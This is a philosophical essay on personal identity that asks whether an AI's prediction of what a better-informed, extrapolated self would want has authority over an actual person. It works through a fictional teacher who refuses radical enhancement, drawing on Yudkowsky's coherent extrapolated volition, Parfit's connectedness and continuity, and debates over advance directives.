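# Personal identity and the authority of an extrapolated self over the actual person

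## The person who refuses and the self who would accept

Philosophers of personal identity ask what makes someone the same being over a lifetime. People use the answers to decide who deserves punishment for an old crime, who should dread tomorrow's operation, or whether a patient with dementia must live by instructions she wrote years earlier. The answers also bear on newer proposals to help people by working out what better-informed versions of them would want. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, a very powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more who they wished to be. Sooner or later, a prediction of that kind will contradict what the actual person says they want.

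Ruth, a fictional 45-year-old, teaches at a secondary school. A clinic offers her a procedure that would make her think about a thousand times faster than any human ever has, with memory and insight to match. She reads the material, asks sensible questions, understands the answers and refuses. She likes her classroom, her marriage and her novels, and she suspects that whoever came out of the clinic would find them all rather dull. An AI system with a very detailed model of her predicts that she would want the procedure if she knew more and reflected for much longer. Even if the prediction is accurate, and her refusal doesn't rest on a mistake that basic information would correct, it is unclear whether what this hypothetical Ruth would want has any authority over the actual one.

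The clinic is offering radical enhancement, a term from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Enhancement means using technology to raise capacities that aren't diseased or injured. Agar mostly welcomes moderate enhancement, which stays within or near present human limits. He rejects radical enhancement, which raises abilities "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, collects Agar's reference points: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting, and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Genes that gave an amateur the speed of today's elite athletes would be a moderate enhancement. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Agar's 2014 book lists radical ones: a fifteen-minute marathon, a thousand-year life and an intellect a thousand times faster than anyone's now. Agar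 draws the same distinction whether the change comes from genes, implants or anything else.

The boundary is blurry. Blackford allows that people could argue over a drug that got a sprinter down to 9.2 seconds for the 100 metres, though not over a device that let her run like a cheetah. The reviewer objects more sharply that computers have already carried human intellectual powers far past anything possible in the eighteenth century, so the definition depends heavily on the word "currently". That objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect Ruth's case, since a thousandfold jump is far beyond any plausible boundary.

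### Three beings who might want it

"The Ruth who would want it" can refer to several different beings, and arguments about enhancement slide easily from one to another.

The extrapolated self is the version of Ruth that the AI system predicts or simulates by giving her more knowledge, more thought and more self-control. She serves as a judge whom nobody will ever meet. The system works out what she would want and reports it to the actual Ruth. She need not be radically enhanced herself, but the more a procedure adds to her, the closer she comes to being so.

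Ruth's ordinary future self is Ruth at 60, after fifteen more years of marking essays. Unless she dies before then, she will exist whether or not anyone runs a prediction. She may regret the refusal or may have forgotten it.

The enhanced successor is the being who would exist if Ruth went through with the procedure. If she keeps refusing, that being will never exist.

In ordinary arguments, people appeal to these selves in different words. "You'd agree if you really thought it through" appeals to the extrapolated self, "you'll come round" to the ordinary future self, and "you'll thank us afterwards" to the enhanced successor. The promise of thanks is by far the weakest of these arguments. Blackford points out that radical enhancement would change the standards by which enhanced people later judged the decision to enhance. So the successor's gratitude might be just another effect of the procedure,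 which she would feel whether or not Ruth had been right to refuse. An extrapolated self at least arrives at her wish through knowledge and reflection, which normally improve judgment.

Agar thinks it also matters which future a person actually faces. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he gives an enhanced self a say only over people who expect to become enhanced. Ruth doesn't expect to, so on his view an enhanced self would have no say over her.

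### The refuser's argument

Ruth has a short answer to the AI system:

1. The self that wants enhancement is not Ruth.
2. Only Ruth's own wishes have authority over Ruth.
3. So that self's wish has no authority over Ruth.

Anyone who accepts both premises, and means the same thing by "Ruth" throughout, has to accept the conclusion. An opponent must therefore either deny the premise about identity and hold that the extrapolated self is Ruth under better conditions, or deny the premise about authority and hold that someone else's wish can have a claim on Ruth.

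The identity premise looks implausible when the extrapolation is small. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A Fred who knew this would ask for box B, and nobody treats that better-informed Fred as a different person. People just say that Fred wants box B. But Fred lacks only one fact that his extrapolated self has, and he would be grateful to learn it. Ruth, by contrast, still refuses the procedure even though she has the facts about it that anyone could give her.

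The authority premise has a long tradition behind it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". Blackford offers more modern support. He thinks it plausible that people have no alternative to choosing by the desires and values they have now, rather than those they expect to have later. He adds that present values usually include some openness to change. Ruth might want to be guided by wiser versions of herself, and then the extrapolated wish would get its authority from one of her actual wishes. But she would still decide how far that openness went, and she might well not extend it to the clinic.

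Medical ethics has an argument with almost the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a woman who prizes her intellect and leaves instructions not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. When she does develop it, she stops caring about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that such a drastic psychological change results in a numerically new individual, so the interests of the woman who wrote the instructions are not a proper basis for decisions about the patient.

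Critics disputed both premises there too. David DeGrazia questioned a common argument for the claim about identity. He argued that even if the patient is no longer a person, it doesn't follow that she is a new individual, because a human being may be able to stop being a person and survive. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted the loss of identity for the sake of argument but still gave the earlier woman authority, through "something like a property right" over a successor who is no longer a person. Ruth's extrapolated self can't have authority over her on that basis, because Ruth is a person by anyone's standards, and Buchanan and Brock agree that one person may not take control of another's affairs. Ruth's position is also stronger because her extrapolated self has never existed or made a decision, unlike the woman who wrote the instructions.

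Even if the refuser's argument fails, it doesn't follow that the extrapolated self has authority over Ruth. Suppose the extrapolated self is Ruth. Ruth at nineteen was also Ruth, and she may have badly wanted to drop out and follow a band around Europe, but nobody thinks this settles what Ruth should do at 45.

### What "not Ruth" could mean

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is having the same qualities, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. In the examples from *Personal Identity*, a Broadview Press textbook chapter, two new dimes are qualitatively identical, and George W. Bush is numerically identical to the forty-third president of the United States. Often only one of these relations holds. To use the ages in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), a woman of fifty may have little in common with herself at ten and still be numerically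 the same person.

Everyday talk blurs the difference between changing and ceasing to exist. When friends say that someone came back from the war "a different person", they mean that he changed, and he could have changed only if he still existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry makes the same point with a woman called Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. When we ask whether Baffles is still the person she used to be, we assume that she has survived and ask what sort of person she is now.

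So the refuser's argument could fail without anybody noticing, because its two premises may rely on different senses of being Ruth. "The self that wants enhancement is not Ruth" is easy to accept if it means that the extrapolated self has different values and a different outlook. "Only Ruth's own wishes have authority over Ruth" sounds right if it denies authority to numerically different people, such as neighbours or clinic staff. In those senses, the premises don't support the refuser's conclusion, because a much-changed Ruth is still Ruth. The refuser has to show either that the extrapolated self is numerically someone else or that a big enough difference in outlook takes away authority by itself.

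Theories of identity mostly deal with persistence, meaning what it takes for a being that exists at one time to exist at another. They don't apply directly to the extrapolated self, because she exists only in a prediction, if she exists at all. The natural way to apply them is to imagine Ruth going through all that learning and reflection, and then ask whether Ruth would still be there at the end.

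The theories give different answers because they disagree about what it takes for a person to persist. On the psychological view, a future being is Ruth if its mental life descends from hers through an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and other mental states. Animalists hold that Ruth is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does, whatever happens to her mind. Narrative theorists ask instead which actions and traits belong to a person, and answer that they are the ones that fit into an intelligible story of her life. On the further-fact view, identity is something beyond all these continuities, which are evidence of it but do not guarantee it.

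We can also ask whether numerical identity deserves all this attention. Suppose surgeons are about to put Ruth's brain into a stranger's head, and whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless somebody pays a large sum beforehand. If Ruth and the stranger are both entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? This is the question of what matters in survival. The obvious answer is whichever of them will wake up.

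The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed, and a standard reason for siding with him is a case called fission. Surgeons divide Ruth's brain and transplant each half into a different empty head, and both of the people who wake up have her memories and character. They can't both be Ruth, since they are two people and she is one. On the most common psychological account neither of them is, and Ruth has ceased to exist. Yet if only one half had survived, that same account would say that Ruth had survived with it, and it is hard to see why a second success should turn the first into a death. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what people have reason to care about. What matters is that someone in the future stands in the right psychological relation to them, which he called Relation R. (Other philosophers, Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks among them, have defended the importance of identity.)

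John Danaher, explaining Agar's views for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, separates metaphysical identity from evaluative identity, which covers whatever makes a person's continued existence worthwhile to her. So when Ruth says "that wouldn't be me", she could grant that the enhanced successor would be numerically the same woman and still mean that the successor's life holds nothing she has reason to look forward to.

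### What authority could mean

The word "authority" in the refuser's argument is no clearer than the word "Ruth". At least three things might go by that name.

A wish has evidential authority if it is good evidence of what would benefit the person. White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, illustrates this with a restaurant example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A diner normally does best to order for herself, because she knows her tastes. If the menu is in a language she can't read, someone else may choose better. If a friend knows both the language and her tastes, the friend's wish that she have the fish is a reason for her to have it.

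A wish has representative authority if it counts as the person's own decision. A colleague with better taste might pick a nicer present for someone's spouse, for example, but people want to choose such things themselves because the choice expresses what they value. White concludes that nobody can make this kind of expressive choice on someone else's behalf. Medicine comes close to an exception. When a patient can no longer decide, the law often directs a surrogate to reconstruct the decision the patient would have made, and treats this as a way of respecting the patient's autonomy. But Ruth can still decide, and a reconstruction of her decision would conflict with the one she actually made.

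A wish has constitutive authority if it makes the thing wished for good for the person. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a sailor who cares about preserving his beautiful wooden boat. On one natural reading, saving the boat benefits the sailor because he cares about it, and wouldn't benefit a man who was indifferent to boats. Ideal advisor theories give this authority to the wishes of a fully informed, fully rational version of a person, so that what is good for her is whatever that version would want for her. If such a theory is true, and Ruth's extrapolated self comes close enough to the ideal, then Ruth has turned down something good for her, however she feels about it.

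The premise that only Ruth's own wishes have authority over her is much more plausible on some of these readings than on others. It is plainly false of evidential authority, since the friend's advice is worth having even though she isn't the diner. Ruth might learn something from the extrapolated self's wish even if that self were a complete stranger. To reject the wish as evidence, Ruth would have to argue that the extrapolated self is a poor guide to what is good for a woman like her, and that depends more on how alike they are than on whether they are numerically identical. White makes a related point about choices for the future. Whichever theory of identity is correct, a person has special insight into her later self's interests only if the psychological ties between them are strong enough.

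The premise is close to a truism for representative authority, because a decision can hardly count as Ruth's own if it is somebody else's. The argument then depends on whether the extrapolated self is someone else. Constitutive authority is a harder case because, although it would be strange if a stranger's desire could make something good for Ruth, defenders of ideal advisors will deny that the advisor is a stranger.

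Evidence about what is good for someone also doesn't give others permission to act on it. The friend who is right about the fish isn't entitled to order it over the diner's protests. A further reason Scanlon gives for valuing choice, which White calls its symbolic value, explains why. Taking from an adult a decision that adults normally make for themselves treats her as lacking an adult's standing. White argues that this value, unlike the benefits of choosing well, doesn't depend on a close psychological tie to the self who will live with the result. Ruth would therefore have a complaint if the clinic went ahead without her consent, even if the AI system had predicted her extrapolated self perfectly.

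## How extrapolation produces a distant self

How much weight the prediction about Ruth deserves depends on what the AI system did to its model of her to get it. Yudkowsky designed CEV for humankind as a whole, but, as LessWrong's wiki entry on CEV notes, people often use the name for what an idealized version of one person would want. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2012), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, call this Personal CEV, and it is the version that applies to Ruth. Yudkowsky didn't want to start with it. He argued that a collective procedure can later hand decisions back to individuals, whereas an individual one fixes for good whatever rules the programmers chose for how people's wishes interact. (He also worried about what extrapolating infants on their own would produce.)

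### From a mind to a predicted wish

The AI starts from a model of the person's mind, which could be a complete readout of her brain or something much rougher. It then works out what she would wish for if someone upgraded that mind. In Yudkowsky's ideal version, someone would insert new knowledge, have the person sit and think for a year, and see what her opinion was after fifty years of growing up. The AI approximates the result without doing any of this to Ruth, and preferably without simulating her in such detail that the simulation becomes a person too.

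Adding knowledge is the easiest step to make precise. A commenter under Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, writing as CEV's designer, gives the example of a man about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model of his decisions predicts that he will drink it. But if the model treats his choice as a function D(V, B) of his ultimate values, V, and his beliefs, B, the AI can replace B with its own better beliefs, B*, and run the model again. The resulting choice, D(V, B*), is to leave the glass alone. In the example of Fred's diamond, the AI likewise corrects his belief about the boxes without changing his values.

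Adding time to think has a less clear-cut effect. In Yudkowsky's simple case, you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought you would prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. You still want the banana, but people with more time also consider arguments about what to want. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website that explains Yudkowsky's ideas, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets until a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations changes his mind. In this case, V itself may have changed.

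Adding self-command changes V. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is acting out of hatred and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The AI has weakened one of Fred's desires, but a belief he already held justified the change.

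It is less clear what would justify a similar change in Ruth. She may wish she were more patient, but she doesn't wish she were less fond of her classroom. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky says the AI should count only the desires and traits that the person would want it to count, and should settle this before asking what she would choose. He also says it shouldn't model the person she would become if she made her decisions alone in a padded cell, so the simulated Ruth should at least be able to debate her decisions with her husband and colleagues.

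Extrapolation produces a predicted wish. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, marks such wishes with an asterisk. If the prediction is right, Ruth wants* enhancement even though she doesn't want it.

In the diamond example, want and want* are so close that hardly anyone notices the difference. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks him the harder question of what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need whole disciplines his people don't have, answers to moral questions he doesn't know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Even a successful crash course would take years, and Freds with slightly different histories would probably write different AIs. They would also have rejected many of the beliefs they grew up with. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any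 of these future Freds, but leaves the question open.

He points out instead that Fred already has wishes that apply to the matter. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Similarly, Ruth can't picture life at a thousand times her present speed, but she can say now, without any extrapolation, that she wouldn't want a life in which she no longer cared about her husband.

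### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how an extrapolated wish can go wrong or end up far from what the person currently wants. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person and how firm the steps that led to it were. The zero point is her actual decision, which in Ruth's case is no. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it. A medium-distance wish would take long education and argument, after which it would seem very obvious to her. She would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from merely outrageous or annoying.

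Ruth's predicted wish isn't at short distance, since people have explained the procedure to her and she still refuses. Whether it is at medium or long distance depends on her extrapolated self's reasons. If that self wants a thousand-year life because she now thinks a very long marriage would be a better one, a patient friend might persuade the actual Ruth of this in a few years, and the distance would be medium. If she wants enhancement for the sake of projects whose point only a much faster mind could see, no amount of patient explanation would persuade the actual Ruth, and the distance would be long. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. For Ruth, such a reason might be a long record of the AI being right about her on matters she could check.

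Ruth can test a short-distance wish herself by listening to the explanation, but a medium-distance wish becomes obvious to her only after the education. If that education changed her values as well as her beliefs, her later verdict doesn't show that the actual Ruth was missing anything.

Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at medium distance, but suspects we would call it short if self-modification were routine. So Ruth's predicted wish might count as closer to her if half her neighbours had been to the clinic. Distance therefore mainly measures how hard it would be to explain one self to the other, and is a poor measure of whether they are the same person or even of how much they share.

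Spread describes how unpredictable the wish is. You might, for example, have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The AI system gave an unqualified prediction about Ruth. If it had modelled a thousand plausible courses of reflection, with different books and different friends, and she had ended up wanting enhancement in six hundred, "She would want it" would be a misleading report. Yudkowsky expects uncertainty about what kind of person to be to affect hundreds or millions of other decisions, and few choices seem to raise that uncertainty more directly than Ruth's. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait. He explains elsewhere that "coherent" in CEV means the AI should act only on the extrapolated wishes that agree, which may not be all of them.

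Muehlhauser and Williamson adapt another way to handle disagreement from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different moments in her life and along different paths, and have some of them vote and trade as a parliament. In one reply to their post, the number of versions depends on how many the hardware can model. A parliament would produce an answer about Ruth, but if it voted six hundred to four hundred for the clinic, four hundred well-informed versions of her would still agree with the actual Ruth.

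Muddle is self-contradiction, as in Yudkowsky's example of a person who wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain indignantly if she didn't. Ruth would be muddled if she would miss her novels after enhancement but resent losing the chance if she weren't enhanced. Nothing in her refusal suggests this. She might well be content either way, which isn't muddle, but then her contentment after the procedure would be no argument for having it. Similarly, in Arbital's pizza example, giving a vegetarian pepperoni isn't much help, even if pepperoni would taste best to him.

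### A strong "don't" and a weak "do this"

Yudkowsky warns that extrapolating far enough may produce a self too powerful and alien for your present self to comprehend. He thinks distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that", because ruling out a narrow range of futures takes less influence than steering people into one. Suppose there is an 80% probability that distant selves attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can follow. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

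Yudkowsky's rule favours people who refuse enhancement. "Get enhanced" is a case of "do this", so a distant self who wanted it would have little say unless the prediction met a much higher standard. The equivalent of protecting the cheesecakes would be to keep the option open, perhaps by warning Ruth before she did anything that ruled out the procedure later. But if her distant selves were horrified by enhancement, their warning would carry a lot of weight.

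The message to Ruth counts as steering, though an enthusiast might call it a warning that she'll regret turning this down. Any instruction can be reworded as a prohibition, but Yudkowsky's distinction depends on how much of the future a message would rule out. A warning against refusing rules out almost every life Ruth might otherwise lead and leaves one narrow kind. The case for calling the message a warning is stronger if this is her last chance, because she can then keep the option only by taking it, and the rule gives no clear answer.

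Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky removes these rules from his initial design. He says he had confused a design for finding out what humanity wants with a guess at what a pleasant resulting world would be like. The rules about influence belong to the guess, and could return to the initial design only if they didn't make it too hard to write better rules later. Protection against distant selves would therefore depend mostly on whether humanity's extrapolated selves chose to keep it, which is not very reassuring for someone in Ruth's position. But he moved the rules because a demand for near-unanimity might leave humankind stuck with the programmers' first attempt. That worry has little to do with Ruth and the clinic, and the case for discounting advice she can't understand is as good as it was before.

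Yudkowsky supports Ruth more directly when he writes about friends. He says people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and much too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". So Ruth's husband couldn't book her into the clinic and claim to be acting on her behalf. But Yudkowsky says that different precautions apply to superintelligent AI, and neither of his reasons would apply to an AI that predicted people very well and had no evolved urge to meddle.

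Yudkowsky also says that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to move his opinions towards it. In the same answer, though, he calls it silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be opposing "the place you would have otherwise gone". The first remark is about humankind's CEV and the second is about one's own, so the second applies to Ruth. But the second remark's description doesn't fit her. Left to herself, Ruth will go on to be a 60-year-old teacher, and no ordinary course of her life leads to the mind in the prediction.

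He didn't intend his AI to have this conversation with Ruth. He guesses that a CEV that argued with people, or even showed its reasoning, would hurt them, because they need to work out their own philosophies. On that view, the AI system shouldn't have told her about its prediction.

### Consulting a self who is already enhanced

In CEV, "thought faster" includes thinking smarter as well as having more time to think. Yudkowsky, who calls this choice arbitrary, gives the example of running existing mental processes on more computing power or more neurons. Arbital's restatement goes further, to what people would want* if they knew everything the AI knew and could think as fast as the AI, which is a superintelligence. So to find out whether Ruth would want to think a thousand times faster, the procedure may consult a version of her who already does.

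This undermines the main advantage the extrapolated self had over the enhanced successor. The successor's thanks count for little because the enhancement may have produced them. If the AI has given its simulated Ruth the same enhancement, it may have produced her wish too. Asking her is a bit like asking someone who emigrated decades ago whether to emigrate, since the emigrant knows the new country far better than someone still deciding but is no longer homesick.

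Leaving intelligence out of the procedure would not obviously improve it. A Ruth who has only read more and thought longer is recognizably close to the actual one, but she may not know what she would be turning down. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating her gradually. The AI has to begin with Ruth as she is, not with an ideal of wisdom, and ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. It can then put the same question to a Ruth who is wiser by that standard, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the actual Ruth. The first step already makes her think faster, though, before she has agreed that speed makes anyone wiser. Each later version would be wiser by a standard that the previous version had chosen, but the actual Ruth would have chosen none of these standards.

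This gradual process makes CEV a form of extrapolation. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish it from idealization, in which a theorist stipulates a version of the person with certain perfect traits, such as infinite speed of thought and knowledge of every logical truth. An extrapolated version is what the person would be like if she underwent particular changes or experiences. She needn't be ideal in any way, but there has to be a path to her from the original person. An idealized version of Ruth needs no such path, so a theorist could choose its traits without considering Ruth at all.

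Muehlhauser and Williamson class CEV as extrapolation, but "knew everything the AI knew" sounds more like a trait someone stipulates than a stage in anyone's life. The commenter with the bleach example suspects that neither method is enough, because a faithful model of human decisions would be very messy, and getting consistent advice from it would take more than adding knowledge and running it forward. If so, the AI has partly constructed the wish it predicts, and perhaps no course of reflection would have led Ruth to it.

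Muehlhauser and Williamson can accept some of this, because they treat Personal CEV as a reasonably accurate way for an AI to find out what is of value to someone. On this view, the extrapolated wish is only evidence of what is of value to her. Arbital's moral theory makes the stronger claim that what is right, for a person at a given moment, just is the result of extrapolating her mind as it is at that moment. A pill that made you want to kill people would therefore change what you want without making killing right. By the same reasoning, the enhanced successor's approval can't make the procedure right for Ruth.

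The extrapolated self's approval could have authority over Ruth, provided the right sort of process produced that self from Ruth's mind. Arbital allows valid arguments and excludes things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain. Its test is whether the person herself would endorse the conditions. Extra neurons are hard to classify because they may both let Ruth follow arguments that were beyond her and change which arguments she finds convincing, and it would be difficult to tell these effects apart. Ruth's refusal when someone offered her extra capacity is evidence that she wouldn't endorse adding them, but she was refusing it for her own life and might not mind a simulation having it.

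### Who chooses the changes

Supporters and critics of Personal CEV returned to this question in 2026, mainly while arguing about dictators. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, describes an extrapolation in which the person can learn any fact he likes and "could choose to make himself smarter and wiser". Given the same choice, Ruth might read everything, decline to be made smarter, and end up as a very well-informed teacher who still likes her job. The AI's prediction would be much more impressive if it held even when Ruth had chosen every increase in her intelligence. Habryka thinks most people's extrapolations would turn out fairly well, but he allows that humans may diverge radically from one another as they reflect and change themselves.

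Commenters on a reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), disagreed about whether extrapolating even one person would always give the same result. One gave the example of someone who dislikes beer. She can keep drinking it until she enjoys it and is glad she did, or she can never start and miss nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and which one she reaches depends only on her history. Another commenter thought that such differences mostly come from a failure to think things through. On this view, tastes rest on hidden beliefs, which is why one bout of food poisoning can make a favourite dish disgusting, and someone who fully revised her old beliefs in the light of new ones would reach the same result whatever order the new ones came in.

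If Ruth's love of teaching rests on a mistake, enough learning should lead every version of her to the same answer. If it is more like a taste for beer, one Ruth could be glad she had the procedure and another glad she refused it, and neither would be correcting the other. The food poisoning example shows that some tastes respond to facts, but not that all do. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, also doesn't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

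Using a person's actual later preferences instead of hypothetical ones doesn't avoid the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test called reflective endorsement, J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T), which scores how far the person's preferences at a later time T (θ_T) support the course that events actually took (τ). If Ruth had the procedure, those preferences would belong to her enhanced successor, so on this test alone a procedure could score well by producing someone who approved of it.

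The first commenter wanted to give the earlier self more control, so that before a safeguard could be removed, "the future me has to convince the current me". Another suggested trying out each major change for a while, rolling it back, and letting the original person decide from the record whether to make it again. Frequent checks would catch a single change with a horrible side effect, but they might miss thousands of small changes that each seemed reasonable and together produced a psychopath, so some trials would have to be long.

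Under such a rule, Ruth's extrapolated self would have to persuade her before anyone acted on the wish, which would bring the wish down to short or medium distance. The commenter who proposed the rule recognized that the future self might be much smarter and also evil. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would rule out part of this danger by making honesty a fixed constraint that no extrapolated wish can override. An AI then couldn't trick Ruth into the clinic, even if her extrapolated self would have approved. But an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than she does might still be able to make her an honest case for almost anything.

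## Measuring the tie by psychological connectedness and continuity

A long series of small, reasonable changes can add up to a large one. Yudkowsky's distance doesn't measure how much of Ruth would remain after such a series, but *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) offers a rough way to do so.

### Counting connections

He starts with direct psychological connections. Today's Ruth has one with yesterday's Ruth if she remembers something yesterday's Ruth experienced (last night's film), does something yesterday's Ruth intended to do (ring the plumber), or still has one of her beliefs, desires or other traits (fondness for her husband). There may be several thousand of these connections between one day and the next.

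Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections", and it comes in degrees. One connection isn't enough to make two people the same person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has never been to Antarctica receives another person's memory of walking there, but plainly doesn't become that person. Parfit doubts that anyone can say precisely how many connections are enough, but he suggests that connectedness is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold from day to day in nearly everybody's actual life.

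Strong connectedness can't be what makes Ruth the same person over time, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness isn't. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Thomas Reid used this against John Locke, who based identity on memory. In Reid's story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, a boy of ten steals apples. At forty he is a brave officer who captures an enemy standard and still remembers the apples. At eighty he is a general who remembers the standard but has forgotten the apples. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy.

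Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, who was strongly connected to himself the day before that, and so on. But he was not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier, because he had far fewer connections to that self than people normally have from one day to the next.

His solution is psychological continuity, "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness". The general is continuous with the boy if a chain of selves links them, each strongly connected to the next. Continuity is transitive because a chain from A to B and a chain from B to C together form a chain from A to C. It also has no degrees. Parfit (1973) had earlier compared "continuous with" to "related to", which can apply to a distant cousin as fully as to a daughter.

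According to what he calls the Psychological Criterion, a later person is Ruth if and only if she is psychologically continuous with Ruth, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no other person is also continuous with Ruth. Being Ruth consists in nothing more than facts like these. The last condition, the no-branching clause, causes many problems later.

Supporters of the criterion disagree about the right kind of cause. On the narrow version, the cause must be the normal one, which includes the survival of Ruth's brain. Direct tampering with the brain therefore breaks continuity if it causes radical and unwanted changes of character. A clinic that enhanced Ruth by force might produce someone else, but the same operation might not if she were willing. Parfit prefers to allow any cause. He compares an abnormal cause to an artificial eye that gives a blind person accurate visual experiences,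 which he considers just as good as seeing even if purists refuse to call it that.

Relation R is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause.

### Ten steps from Ruth

An invented example shows the difference between connectedness and continuity. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 memories, intentions, beliefs and traits that could form connections, and that 1,000 is the normal number of connections over a day. Each step of extrapolation keeps 80% of the previous self's features and replaces the rest. Every self then has 800 connections to the one before, well above the threshold of 500.

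But the share of Ruth's original features that survives n steps is 0.8ⁿ. After three steps 51% are left, just enough for strong connectedness. After four, 41% are left, and after ten, 11%, or 107 of 1,000. The tenth self is psychologically continuous with Ruth because each self is strongly connected to the one before it, but the tenth self isn't strongly connected to Ruth.

These figures assume that each step is equally likely to replace any feature. If the procedure kept revising the same fifth of Ruth's mind, say her opinions on medicine and politics, the other 800 features would survive any number of steps. So to estimate how much of her mind survives, we need to know which features the steps change as well as how many steps there are.

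Counting also gives Ruth's love for her husband the same weight as her memory of lunch. Parfit's definition has no weights, but some of his remarks suggest them. He would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. When he discusses very distant selves, he sets aside connections that aren't distinctive of a person, such as knowing how to swim. The figure of 11% would greatly overstate the tie if the surviving 107 features were mostly things like knowing how to swim and the capitals of Europe, and would understate it if they included her marriage, her sense of humour and her pleasure in teaching.

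Continuity also depends on the route. If the AI jumped straight from Ruth to a self exactly like the tenth one, that single step would keep only 107 connections, so the chain would break. Two indistinguishable selves could therefore differ in whether they were continuous with Ruth, just because one was reached through intermediate selves and the other wasn't. It would be odd to give the first self's wish more weight on that ground alone. If the intermediate selves matter, it is presumably because they had reasons for changing, and the definition of continuity doesn't require any reasons.

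Connectedness can also weaken over an ordinary life, without any extrapolation. If Ruth is like Parfit, she isn't strongly connected to her 25-year-old self. The enhanced successor might even remember Ruth's twenties better than Ruth does, since the clinic promises a better memory.

### No point at which Ruth ends

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) turns Parfit's views into a dilemma for people who hope to become posthuman. Weir imagines a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half of your brain with powerful silicon circuits. You naturally ask whether the person who wakes up will be you. Most people expect a definite answer about who wakes up after an operation, and "partly" doesn't sound like a possible one.

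Parfit argues that sometimes there is no answer to whether a person survives. He imagines a surgeon with many switches, each of which replaces a few of a patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's. In Ruth's case, each switch could replace a few of her features with those of her enhanced successor. If the surgeon flips none, Ruth wakes up. It is hard to believe that one more switch could ever make the difference between her living and dying. But if it never does, she seems to survive even when he flips them all and nothing of her psychology is left.

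The philosopher Bernard Williams drew roughly that conclusion from an earlier version of the case. He thought that if Ruth's brain goes on supporting a living person, that person is Ruth, whatever has happened to her mind.

Parfit blocks this conclusion by changing the body as well. In each successive case, scientists replace more of a person's cells with different ones, so that the body and the mind change together. In the last case, they destroy the original and build a replica of the film star Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. Nobody could think that the original person has survived as this replica. So either there is a sharp line between the cases where the person survives and the cases where they don't, or in some cases there is no answer to whether they survive.

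A sharp line would mean that a few cells and one small trait made the difference between life and death. No experiment could find it, because the people who woke up would believe whatever their altered memories led them to believe. An indivisible soul could supply such a line if it stayed until some point and then left. Parfit accepts that this would answer his argument, but he thinks there is no good evidence for such souls and much evidence against them.

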